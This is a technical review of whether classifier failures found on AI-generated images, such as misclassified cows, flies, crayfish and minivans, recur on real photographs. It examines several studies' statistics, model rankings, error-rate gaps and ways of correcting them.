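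People don't always agree either. In the study by Huang and colleagues, two annotators labelled each picture, and they gave incompatible labels to 588 of the 2,841 pictures in the final set, about one in five. Their overall agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5, the judge model in that study, scored 0.70 against human labels on 202 pictures from real users' prompts, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. It is usually easier to judge whether a picture shows a cow than whether a tiger on a coach's badge counts as a mistake, but people could also disagree about a small cow in sea mist. A tester can report the error rate both with and without the disputed pictures.

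## Whether failures on generated images recur on real photographs

By retesting on fresh pictures and checking that each one shows a cow on a beach, a tester can establish that a classifier fails on generated beach cows. She still doesn't know whether it fails on photographs of them. Generated pictures and photographs can agree in three respects:

- **The failure recurs.** The classifier also does worse on photographs of beach cows than on photographs of other cows.
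- **Rankings agree.** If beach cows are the worst of ten generated subgroups, they are also the worst of ten photographed ones.
- **Error rates match.** An error rate of 19% on generated beach cows means about 19% on photographs.

An engineer deciding which photographs to collect needs only to know that a failure recurs on real photographs. Choosing which of several weaknesses to fix first requires that they rank in the same order on generated images and photographs, and stating how often a product will fail requires that the error rates match. A study can support one of these claims and refute another. For example, if beach scenes raise the error rate from 1% to 4% on generated images and from 15% to 25% on photographs, the failure recurs but the error rates differ widely.

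### The same prompts in other generators

Wiles and colleagues first checked whether the failures they had found occurred only with images from Imagen. They ran the prompts for flies and crayfish, with and without the added description, through DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and generated 30 images from each. The last column of the table gives the result of Fisher's exact test, which is the probability that chance alone would divide the same total number of errors at least as unevenly between the two groups.

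| Generator | Errors counted | Plain prompt | With description | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Flies labelled "bee" | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
| DALL·E 2 | Crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | Errors on flies | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | Errors on crayfish | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0.002 |

Wiles and colleagues call the results for the two generators similar and conclude that the failures generalise. This conclusion is reasonable for crayfish in nets. For flies on flowers, the DALL·E 2 results clearly support it, but the Stable Diffusion results provide almost no support.

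Testing with a second generator is a useful check because each generator leaves its own traces in its images. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a classifier that distinguishes the images of different generators with 100% accuracy, even after blurring. A failure that appears on images from two generators is therefore unlikely to come from the traces of just one of them.

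A failure that appears on images from several generators could still come from something that generators have in common and cameras don't. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers used a generator to recreate 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A network could tell the copies from the originals with high confidence, though not perfectly. Agreement between generators can't rule out that a failure depends on such a difference, so the tester needs to check for it on real photographs.

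### Thirty photographs per query

Wiles and colleagues searched Google Images for "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net", and took 30 images for each query, all containing the true object and measuring at least 256 by 256 pixels. Adding "on flower" to the query raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" from zero to four. They conclude that the failures are general and extend to real photographs.

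These counts are too small to support that conclusion on their own. Fisher's test gives p = 0.49 for the flies, so if flowers made no difference, both errors would still fall in the same group about half the time. For the crayfish, p = 0.11. Pooling the two comparisons gives zero errors in 60 plain photographs and six in 60 with the added condition (p = 0.03). The pooled result is some evidence that at least one of the failures recurs, but it doesn't show which one, and most of the evidence comes from the crayfish.

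The type of fly may also confound the fly comparison. Many of the flies photographed on flowers are hoverflies, and some hoverflies closely resemble bees. If the search for "fly on flower" returned more hoverflies than the search for "fly", the insect rather than the flower could have caused the classifier's two mistakes.

### One hundred photographs per prompt

An appendix to the same paper reports a larger and more informative check. For 36 further pairs of a true class and a wrong label, Wiles and colleagues downloaded the first 100 Google images for the plain prompt and the first 100 for the prompt with the description, and ran five ResNet-50s on them. Adding the description made the wrong label more common in six of the pairs. The table compares four of these with the earlier results on generated images.

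| Class, wrong label and description | Generated, plain | Generated, with description | Google, plain | Google, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin as "hummingbird", flying | 0.0032% | 7.35% | 1.10% | 10.31% |
| African chameleon as "agama", orange and white, on a stick | 0.15% | 1.01% | 1.70% | 4.35% |
| Lighthouse as "submarine", on a small island | 0.041% | 12.5% | 0.38% | 2.68% |
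| Lighter as "candle", with a flame | 5.37% | 41.67% | 0.65% | 2.63% |

The other two were scorpions on a person's hand, labelled "crayfish", and jeeps parked in snow, labelled "snowplow". No pair changed in the opposite direction. If the descriptions had no effect, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so this is modest evidence that some of the failures recur.

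The individual results are mostly weak. Errors on robins rose from about one in 100 images to about ten, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). Errors on lighthouses rose from roughly zero to three, which could easily be chance. Wiles and colleagues report a spread for each figure, but it measures how much the five networks differ on the same photographs, not how much the result would change with another 100 photographs.

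The real photographs were downloaded automatically, and the paper doesn't mention checking them. A search for a lighter with a flame could return some candles, and a search for a jeep in the snow could return a jeep with a plough on the front. If the model labelled these images "candle" and "snowplough", its correct answers would be counted as failures.

For the remaining 30 pairs, none of the networks gave the wrong label to any photograph, with or without the description. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 images were too few. That is plausible for 18 of the pairs, since the wrong label had appeared on fewer than 3% of the generated images with the description. At an error rate of 1%, more than a third of 100-image samples would contain no such errors.

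For the six pairs with the highest error rates on generated images, chance would not plausibly explain an absence of errors in 100 suitable photographs. The ResNet-50 labelled 12.5% of generated images of vertical chains "swing", 41.67% of those of white, fluffy feather boas "Maltese dog", and 75% of those of white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball". Even at 12.5%, the lowest of the six rates, fewer than one in 500,000 samples of 100 suitable photographs would contain no errors.

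These six cases could mean that the failures are much rarer on photographs, or that the search returned few photographs that fitted the description. The second explanation is plausible for envelopes with a red dot, since there may be hardly any on the web, but much less plausible for feather boas, many of which are white and fluffy. If only ten of the 100 photographs had shown a white, fluffy boa, and the classifier had failed on them as often as on the generated images, the chance of no errors would have been about 0.5%.

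This check provides no support for the envelope with a red dot, which matters because it is one of the best examples of a failure that nobody would think to list. Someone could settle the question in an afternoon by drawing red dots on envelopes and photographing them.

### Sixteen orange minivans

Metzen and colleagues tested the snowplow failure on 16 real photographs. They used CLIP to search LAION-5B for the images that best matched "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" and then filtered the results by hand.

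| Classifier | Labelled "snowplow", generated images | Labelled "snowplow", photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% of 400 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% of 400 | 6 of 16 (38%) |

A ResNet-50 also labelled eight of the photographs "snowplow", so the classifiers do make this mistake on real photographs. ConvNeXt-B's six errors in 16 photographs give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 65%, far above its 1% error rate on generated images. If the true rate were 1%, six or more errors would occur in about one in 140 million samples of 16 photographs.

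Part of this increase may come from how Metzen and colleagues chose the photographs. They used CLIP to pick, from five billion images, those closest to a description that the search had selected because it made minivans look like snowplows. The best matches are likely to be extreme cases, with very orange vans and a lot of snow. Some may have been service vehicles with roof lights or other equipment. Metzen and colleagues then filtered the photographs manually, but they don't state their criteria or whether whoever did it knew the classifiers' labels. Removing even a few photographs would matter in a set this small. Eight more photographs that ConvNeXt-B labelled correctly would have lowered its rate from 38% to 25%.

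The more serious omission is that Metzen and colleagues report no results for ordinary photographs of minivans from LAION-5B. Their test therefore shows that the error occurs, but not that the colour, view and background make it more common. The error rate on ordinary photographs may not be close to zero, since the ResNet-50s that Wiles and colleagues tested labelled 5.84% of the Google images for a plain jeep "snowplow". A comparison with just 16 ordinary minivans would have helped, because if neither model had labelled any of them "snowplow", Fisher's test would have given p = 0.02 for ConvNeXt-B and p = 0.002 for VGG16.

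ConvNeXt-B looked about 25 times safer than VGG16 on generated images, but on photographs the two differed by only two errors, a difference that chance could easily explain. A manufacturer who chose ConvNeXt-B because of the generated images might have gained very little.

There is also evidence that failures recur on photographs that nobody chose to match a description. Augustin and colleagues used a guided search to find that CLIP tends to label stone bridges "steel arch bridge", and CLIP makes the same mistake on ImageNet validation photographs of viaducts. Vendrow and colleagues' photographs of plates are only an illustration.

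The transfer between models that Zhang and colleagues found with *ImageNet-D* doesn't count as recurrence, because the new models were still labelling generated images.

### Whether the worst subgroups stay the worst

There is little direct evidence on how well a model's accuracy on generated images predicts which subgroups of a class it classifies least accurately in real photographs. In the DrML study, accuracy on images from an early generator correlated only moderately with accuracy on images from the study's datasets.

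In the Google check by Wiles and colleagues, higher error rates on generated images also didn't correspond to higher rates on photographs, although the check compares failures from different classes. Among the four failures in the table, lighters had the highest error rate on generated images and the lowest on photographs matching the description, while robins and chameleons had the two lowest rates on generated images and the two highest on photographs. Four cases prove little, but the failures with the highest rates of all on generated images, those on feather boas and envelopes, didn't appear on photographs.

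Le Coz and colleagues ranked 1,032 dog subgroups by accuracy on generated images but didn't compare the ranking with results on photographs. That comparison would be nearly impossible for the 258 subgroups of blue or green dogs. The other 774 would make a good test, since photographs of black dogs on beaches or white dogs in the snow are easy to find.

### Whether the best models stay the best

Larger studies have mostly ranked models under a fixed condition. One driving study, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023), tested 40 segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. All were trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from European cities.

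Loiseau and colleagues trained ControlNet, an add-on to Stable Diffusion, to draw street scenes from maps of where the road, cars and buildings should be. They took the maps from Cityscapes and set the conditions by adding phrases such as "in night" to the prompts. Because the generator follows the map, the map gives the correct category of each pixel. They scored each model by how well the regions it predicted overlapped with the correct ones, then compared its score on generated scenes with its score on real photographs taken in the same condition. The table gives the Pearson correlations across the 40 models.

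| Generator | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

These correlations are high, but some correlation would appear even if the generated scenes looked nothing like night or fog, because a good model tends to beat a bad one on almost any test. Loiseau and colleagues therefore also measured how well the ordinary Cityscapes validation photographs predicted the same scores. At night, the correlation for these photographs was less than half that for the generated scenes, so the generated scenes added a lot of information. In fog, the ordinary photographs reached 0.78, slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the larger generator reached 0.89.

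*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested segmentation models on photographs altered by simple image processing, and also found that agreement with real images varied by condition. Average scores on the altered and real images correlated strongly. Artificial snow matched real snow closely, but artificial fog and brightness changes correlated only weakly with the real conditions. A strong correlation between average scores can therefore hide a poor match on the condition a tester cares about.

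In a second experiment, Loiseau and colleagues painted objects that don't belong on a road, such as bathtubs and giraffes, into Cityscapes photographs. They measured how well each model's uncertainty revealed the strange object. On 656 images that people had picked for realism, the results correlated at about 0.8 with those on real photographs of strange objects. The full set of 23,040 images, without this selection, was still useful, though the correlations were somewhat weaker.

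Face recognition provides the broadest comparison of test sets. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested how well 24 models could decide whether two pictures showed the same person, using 12 collections of generated faces and seven standard collections of photographs. They measured how closely each generated collection's ranking of the models agreed with the rankings from photographs, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

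| Generated collection | Average rank correlation with photographs |
|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 0.77 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 |

Model rankings on MorphFace and Vec2Face matched those on the photograph collections nearly as well as the photograph collections' rankings matched one another. On ControlFace10k, the better models tended to rank lower. Only ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE were designed for evaluation, so a collection's stated purpose is no guide to its value as a test. Similarity to photographs isn't a reliable guide either. CemiFace was closer to the photographs than MorphFace or Vec2Face by the FID measure, but model rankings on it were less accurate. The collections with the worst FID scores did also produce poor rankings.

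The most recent comparison, *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), uses pictures taken from drones. Zhi, Du and colleagues report that the best model on synthetic images was also the best on real ones in one case but not in another.

In the first case, four models had to find debris on roads. Zhi and colleagues made 200 test images by using the image editor Nano Banana Pro to add debris to real drone pictures, and people checked and labelled each result. A separate set of 76 real images contained about the same number of pieces of debris per image. The scores are F1, where higher is better.

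| Model | F1, real images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

The four models rank in the same order on the generated images and the real photographs. When Zhi and colleagues resampled the images, Gemini came first in all 10,000 repetitions. The order of the other three is uncertain, because none of the differences between them was clear on both sets. When the researchers cut the generated set to 76 images to match the real one, the full order agreed in only 71% of the repetitions.

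In the second case, they compared four vehicle and pedestrian detectors on 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public drone collection, and on 446 images from a different generator. Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real images and last on the generated ones, which reversed three of the six pairwise comparisons between the detectors. All four scored within about two points of each other on the real images, so a small change could have altered their order. But on the generated images, Faster R-CNN finished almost 13 points behind the top detector, too far to be considered a near tie.

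This second case doesn't isolate the effect of generating the images, because the two test sets also differ in subject. The generated set showed fires, illegal fishing, water rescues and similar scenes, while VisDrone is a general collection. Two sets of real photographs that differed this much might also rank detectors differently. The case still suggests that two test sets aren't interchangeable just because they use the same labels.

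In medicine, the closest comparison is by Stammel and colleagues, who ranked pneumonia classifiers for different scanners using edited and real X-rays. The two sets of rankings agreed only moderately. There seems to be no comparable test yet of X-rays generated from written prompts.

All of these studies address which model to choose for a given condition, such as night driving or debris. A tester searching for systematic failures has one model and wants to know which conditions are worst for it. Generated images that rank models correctly may still rank conditions incorrectly. If a generator draws night scenes that are too easy and fog that is too hard, its images could still rank 40 models correctly in each condition, but they would lead the tester to work on fog when the model's bigger problem is night.

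### Error rates seldom match

Error rates agree least between generated images and real photographs. Wiles and colleagues measured their ResNet-50's baseline failure rates on both generated images and ImageNet's test photographs.

| Class | Failure rate, generated images | Failure rate, ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 18% |

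The photographs were between about 17 and 145 times as likely as the generated images to cause a failure. This gap greatly affects estimates of how much a condition raises the failure rate. Flying made robins over 2,000 times as likely to be taken for hummingbirds on generated images, but only about nine times as likely on photographs. The difference comes almost entirely from the plain robins, since the two error rates for flying robins were fairly close, at 7.35% and 10.31%. Ratios such as "500 times as likely" are therefore the least trustworthy numbers in this literature.

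*CNS-Bench* also found generated images easier to classify than real photographs. Its researchers trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of photographs in ten categories with labels for individual conditions such as weather. The classifier was more accurate on generated images of bad weather than on OOD-CV's photographs of it. They attribute the gap to difficulties in the photographs other than the weather.

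Generated images can be harder or easier for models than real photographs. In the study by Zhi and colleagues, all four debris models scored lower on generated images than on real ones, by 0.08 to 0.21 in F1, while all four vehicle detectors scored higher, by 6 to 20 points. The types of error changed too. Rex-Omni found about as much debris per image in both sets, but its false alarms rose from 1.9 per real image to 10.2 per generated one. The gap depends on both the model and the task, so a tester can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

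Classifiers trained on generated images can do much worse on real photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) describes 13 ResNet-50s, each trained on images from a different generator. They correctly classified 52% to 99% of new images from the same generator, but only 10% to 46% of real photographs. The two classifiers that scored highest on generated images had the two lowest scores on photographs. These results are only an analogy for the usual case, where a classifier trained on photographs is tested on generated images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* also covers models trained only on generated images, but concludes that error on generated images at least indicates the direction of the error on real ones.

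### An experiment that would settle it

A good test of recurrence would fix the list of failure descriptions before collecting any photographs. Otherwise, researchers may drop descriptions that don't work out or reword them to fit the photographs they find. The list should also include some descriptions that didn't raise the error rate on generated images. If the error rate on photographs rises as often for these as for the others, results on generated images don't predict which descriptions will cause failures on photographs.

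People who don't know the classifier's answers should then collect the photographs, using the same sources for those with and without the condition. They could photograph household objects themselves, but they would need to search for photographs of animals and vehicles, with written rules for what counts as, for example, a cow on a beach. They should apply those rules before anyone runs the classifier, which would remove the main doubt about the 16 minivans.

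The number of photographs depends on the size of the effect. Let p₁ be the error rate without the condition, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

photographs in each group. For a rise from 5% to 15%, this gives 140.

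| Error rate without the condition | With the condition | Photographs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |

Fisher's test is a little stricter and would need about 160 in the first case. With 30 photographs in each group, as in the first Google check, it would detect a rise from 5% to 15% only about one time in ten, so a negative result would have been little evidence against such a rise.

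Testing a single description would show only whether that failure recurs. Estimating how often failures recur in general might require a list of 50 descriptions and about 14,000 photographs, at 140 per group, or fewer if several descriptions share a class and can use the same plain photographs. Each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, so even if all 50 failures recurred with a rise of that size, only about 40 would reach statistical significance.

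The same photographs would also show whether the descriptions that are worst on generated images are the worst on real photographs. Comparing error rates would take more photographs, about 540 of a single condition to measure a 15% error rate to within three percentage points.

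## Why generated and real images give different error rates

The same classifier can have a lower error rate on generated images than on photographs, or a higher one, depending on which model generated the images. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested failed on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs, but on only 0.48% of the flies that Imagen generated. It failed on 40% (12 of 30) of the flies that DALL·E 2 generated from the same prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".

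These three figures may not all use the same rule. For Imagen's pictures, Wiles and colleagues counted an error only if the top three labels included neither "fly" nor a closely related class. For DALL·E 2, they seem to have accepted only "fly", and they don't state the rule for the photographs. If they also applied a stricter rule to the photographs, the 8% is too high for a fair comparison. The 8% probably comes from four errors in 50 photographs, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 19%.

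Still, a different rule for counting errors is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Accepting any of the top five labels instead of only the first cuts a ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet from about 24% to about 7%, roughly a factor of three, while the error rates for flies on generated and real images differ 17-fold. Accepting related classes makes little difference for flies, since ImageNet has no other class of two-winged insects. Doing so could matter more for Persian cats, which a classifier can easily confuse with other cats.

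### Unusually typical pictures

Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's pictures are more "canonical" than photographs. A photographer may catch a fly behind a leaf or out of focus, while a generator given a plain prompt probably draws one large, sharp fly most of the time. This difference alone can change the error rate. Suppose a classifier fails on 50% of difficult views and 0.5% of easy ones. If 15% of the photographs are difficult views, its error rate on photographs is 7.9%. If the generator draws only easy views, the error rate on generated images is 0.5%, even though the classifier is equally accurate on each kind of view in both sets.

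Generators also leave out unusual surroundings. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, lost little accuracy on generated images. It suggests that the generators had produced few or no rare combinations, such as a car in the sea. Newer generators give a similar result. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 correctly labelled up to 96.86% of the pictures from three generators. However, those pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, too small to show most differences in fine detail.

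### Pictures that people chose to share

The best-known result in the other direction is from *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?* (Borji, 2022). Borji collected 1,862 pictures by DALL·E 2 and Midjourney from Twitter and Google, in 17 categories such as elephants, pizzas and tractors. He kept only good-quality pictures that people could recognise, then tested ten ImageNet classifiers on them. The best classifier labelled about 60% correctly, compared with 85.4% of ImageNet's photographs. He scored generously, counting "wall clock" as correct for any clock.

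Borji concludes that generated images differ greatly from photographs and that classifiers do poorly on them. But he didn't compare the generated images with photographs of equally odd subjects. People tend to share generated pictures because they are striking, and the classifiers often failed on drawings, unusual objects and pictures with several objects. The best classifier scored below 40% on kites, turtles, squirrels, sunglasses and helmets. But all ten classifiers scored above 90% on pretzels, which should have been difficult too if traces of the generator were the main problem.

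The generated pictures themselves may also cause some of the errors. Borji writes that people recognise the pictures easily, but also that they find some of the difficult ones, such as the kites, hard. He didn't measure human accuracy. In a smaller test, a model answered 77.3% of 241 yes-or-no questions about generated pictures correctly, compared with 94.7% on a standard set of photographs. Borji suspects that unusual content, such as an astronaut riding a horse, caused the difference.

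His study and the Imagen result are therefore compatible, because a plain prompt can produce images of flies that are easier than average to classify, while the prompts people write for fun produce harder images. The generator also matters, since DALL·E 2's images of flies were hard to classify even with a plain prompt.

### Newer generators, worse training images

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* gives a reason to doubt that the gap will shrink as generators improve. The researchers took 13 freely available generators released between 2022 and 2025 and had each one draw 500 pictures of each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as a prompt. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each set of 100,000 pictures and tested it on real photographs. The table shows results for six of the generators, with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs for comparison.

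| Training images | Generator released | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
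| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Classifiers trained on images from newer generators were less accurate on photographs, though the decline was uneven. Three other types of classifier showed the same trend, as did models trained to find or outline objects. Generators that scored higher on following prompts tended to produce worse training images. Release date isn't the only factor. The "turbo" version of Stable Diffusion XL, which draws pictures in fewer steps, came out in the same year as the ordinary version, but training on its images gave an accuracy of only 10.3%. All the generators also used the same low guidance setting, which may have suited some better than others.

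Researchers looked for the cause by removing one kind of information at a time. The gap between training on generated images and training on real ones was smaller when classifiers used depth maps, which keep shapes but discard colour and texture, than when they used ordinary pictures. The gap was much larger when classifiers saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so had to rely on texture. Newer generators therefore seem to get the shape and layout of objects roughly right but their texture wrong.

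Part of the texture problem comes from the autoencoder, which compresses an image before the generator works on it and expands it afterwards. When the researchers passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained classifiers on the results, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%. For classifiers that received only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. But training on the same generator's pictures lowered overall accuracy by 27.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for the autoencoder alone, so most of the gap must have other causes.

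The researchers' main explanation is that newer generators produce a narrower range of images. They measured this with *coverage*, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image nearby in CLIP's embedding space, and *density*, which is high when many generated images are close to the same photographs. Models trained on images with higher coverage and lower density did better on photographs. The newer generators often put the object in the centre, in front of a plain or blurred background.

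Longer prompts raised coverage and accuracy, especially for generators that had done badly with class names, but hardly improved texture. The researchers made these prompts by having a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* makes clear that the downward trend applies to simple prompts. A tester can't write such detailed descriptions without photographs, or at least a good idea of what the photographs would contain.

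These results measure how useful generated images are for training, not whether a failure on generated images recurs on photographs. A generator that draws dull minivans by default might still draw a good orange one in the snow, and a few such pictures could expose a real failure even if thousands would make poor training data.

The researchers also made the reverse comparison, which is more relevant to testing, by giving generated images to a classifier trained on photographs. The classifier did well on them, and images from newer generators were increasingly easy for it to classify. A better generator may therefore make the baseline failure rate for plain prompts even less realistic. But better generators follow prompts more closely in some respects, such as colour, though the version 2 releases of Stable Diffusion were worse than version 1.5 for PromptAttack.

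### Layout, texture and the meaning of a label

Generators given the same prompt produce images that differ in many details the prompt leaves open. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* examines some of these differences in four recent generators. A program given only measures of texture identified the right generator 99.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 59.5% using only the outlines of objects, partly because Qwen-Image draws larger objects than the others, and up to 71.8% using written descriptions of the backgrounds. Object size and background can both affect a classifier's errors, though the study didn't measure whether they did.

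People are poor at noticing these differences between generators. After studying nine examples from each of two generators, participants matched new pictures to the right generator only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People who check that every picture shows a realistic cow will therefore miss much of what distinguishes one generator's cows from another's.

How much texture matters probably depends on the task. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) added increasing amounts of generator artefacts to real images and trained classifiers on them. Any amount lowered accuracy at telling aircraft models apart, which depends on details such as the engines. On ImageNet, accuracy didn't fall significantly until the artefacts were fairly strong. Real aircraft images with heavy artefacts were still better training data than fully generated ones, so the content of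 the generated images must also have lowered accuracy. These are training results too, but they suggest that testers should worry more about artefacts when the classes differ in small details.

Error rates can also differ because a generator may depict a different sense of a class name than the dataset does. Wiles and colleagues' prompt for lighthouses was "a realistic photograph of a beacon (structure)", but a beacon can also be a signal fire or a light on a mast. The classes in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* include the ambiguous names "drumstick" and "brass", and ImageNet's photographs of "brass" show memorial plaques. A generator that draws trumpets for "brass" has followed the prompt, but a classifier trained on those trumpets will fail on the plaques. Prompts based on real photographs correct this mismatch as well as adding variety, so some of their benefit may come from the correction.

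### Correcting the error rate

Matching the generator to the dataset removes some of these differences. Vendrow and colleagues use Textual Inversion, which can generate plates with food on them, like those in ImageNet. However, it needs photographs of the class and may still leave out difficult views.

Comparing a condition with a generated baseline avoids the need for photographs. Let g(z) be the error rate on generated images with condition z, and r(z) the rate on photographs with the same condition. The offset is b(z) = r(z) − g(z). If 0 stands for a plain prompt, then

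[r(z) − r(0)] − [g(z) − g(0)] = b(z) − b(0).

A condition therefore raises the error rate equally on both kinds of image only if it leaves the offset unchanged. In Wiles and colleagues' check with Google images, flying raised the share of robins labelled "hummingbird" by similar amounts, 7.3 percentage points on generated images and 9.2 on photographs. But a flame raised the share of lighters labelled "candle" by 36 points on generated images and only 2 on photographs.

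A tester with some photographs can estimate the offset instead. For example, she might have 1,000 generated pictures of cows in each of five settings, and several hundred photographs of cows in every setting except beaches, for which she has only 20.

| Invented example | Error rate, generated | Error rate, photographs | Offset in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 2% | 8% | 6 |
| Barn | 5% | 13% | 8 |
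| Snow | 9% | 14% | 5 |
| Road | 6% | 11% | 5 |
| Beach | 19% | 7 errors in 20 | ? |

Using only the 20 beach photographs, she would estimate an error rate of 35%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 59%. Taking the offset from those same photographs wouldn't help, because it would be 16 points, and adding that to 19% gives 35% again. The generated pictures become useful when she takes the average offset from the other settings, which is 6 points and gives a corrected estimate of 25% for beaches. Allowing for the variation among the four offsets, the interval is roughly 20% to 30%.

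That narrower interval assumes the beach is like the other settings. If the generator draws beach cows unusually close up, the offset could be much larger, and 20 photographs are a weak check on that. Even if the true error rate were 45%, the model would make seven or fewer errors on them about one time in four. Real offsets can also vary far more than in this example. In the Google check, they ranged from about +3 points for flying robins to −39 for lighters with a flame, although those were different classes.

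Generating more images doesn't reduce this uncertainty. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which analysts who treated synthetic data as real got biased results and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals.

Several recent projects therefore combine real and generated data. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) argues that a small random sample of real data, together with synthetic data, can be enough to estimate a model's average error. This method is better suited to estimating the overall error rate than the error rate on a rare subgroup, which may not appear in the real sample at all.

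*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) adds protection against bad synthetic data. One of its tests gives each image a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. For robins, there were too few real photographs to narrow the set, so it contained 30 labels. Generated images alone narrowed it to two on average, but with no guarantee that the sets would contain the right label for real photographs as often as intended. Combining real and generated images gave an average of 3.8 labels. The combined method never returns a smaller set than the real photographs would justify under a somewhat looser error limit, so misleading generated images can do only limited harm. The same principle could apply to error rates, but this test doesn't estimate them.

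The most direct test of generated images for comparing subgroups comes from medicine. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested five disease classifiers trained on real images. It used a large real test set of 71,037 image slices, a small real set of 16,761, and a generated set as big as the large real one. Patient subgroups ranked in exactly the same order on the generated set as on the large real set. Rankings on the small real set matched those on the large one less closely, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.68 on two performance measures.

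The small real set gave better estimates of the size of the errors for subgroups where it had enough examples, and generated images gave better estimates for the rest. The researchers recommend using generated images to find the subgroups that need attention, then taking each error rate from whichever source is less biased for a subgroup of that size. A tester without a large real set can't measure that bias directly. Ranking patient groups is also probably easier than ranking thousands of combinations of colour, weather and background.

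*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) describes a way to compare small real samples with large synthetic ones, using subgroups that have plenty of real data. The researchers set aside 80% of a subgroup's real data as the reference and treat the other 20% as the small sample a tester would normally have. They then measure how far that sample and a large synthetic one each fall from the reference. A tester of image classifiers could do the same with images of cows in meadows before trusting generated images of cows on beaches.
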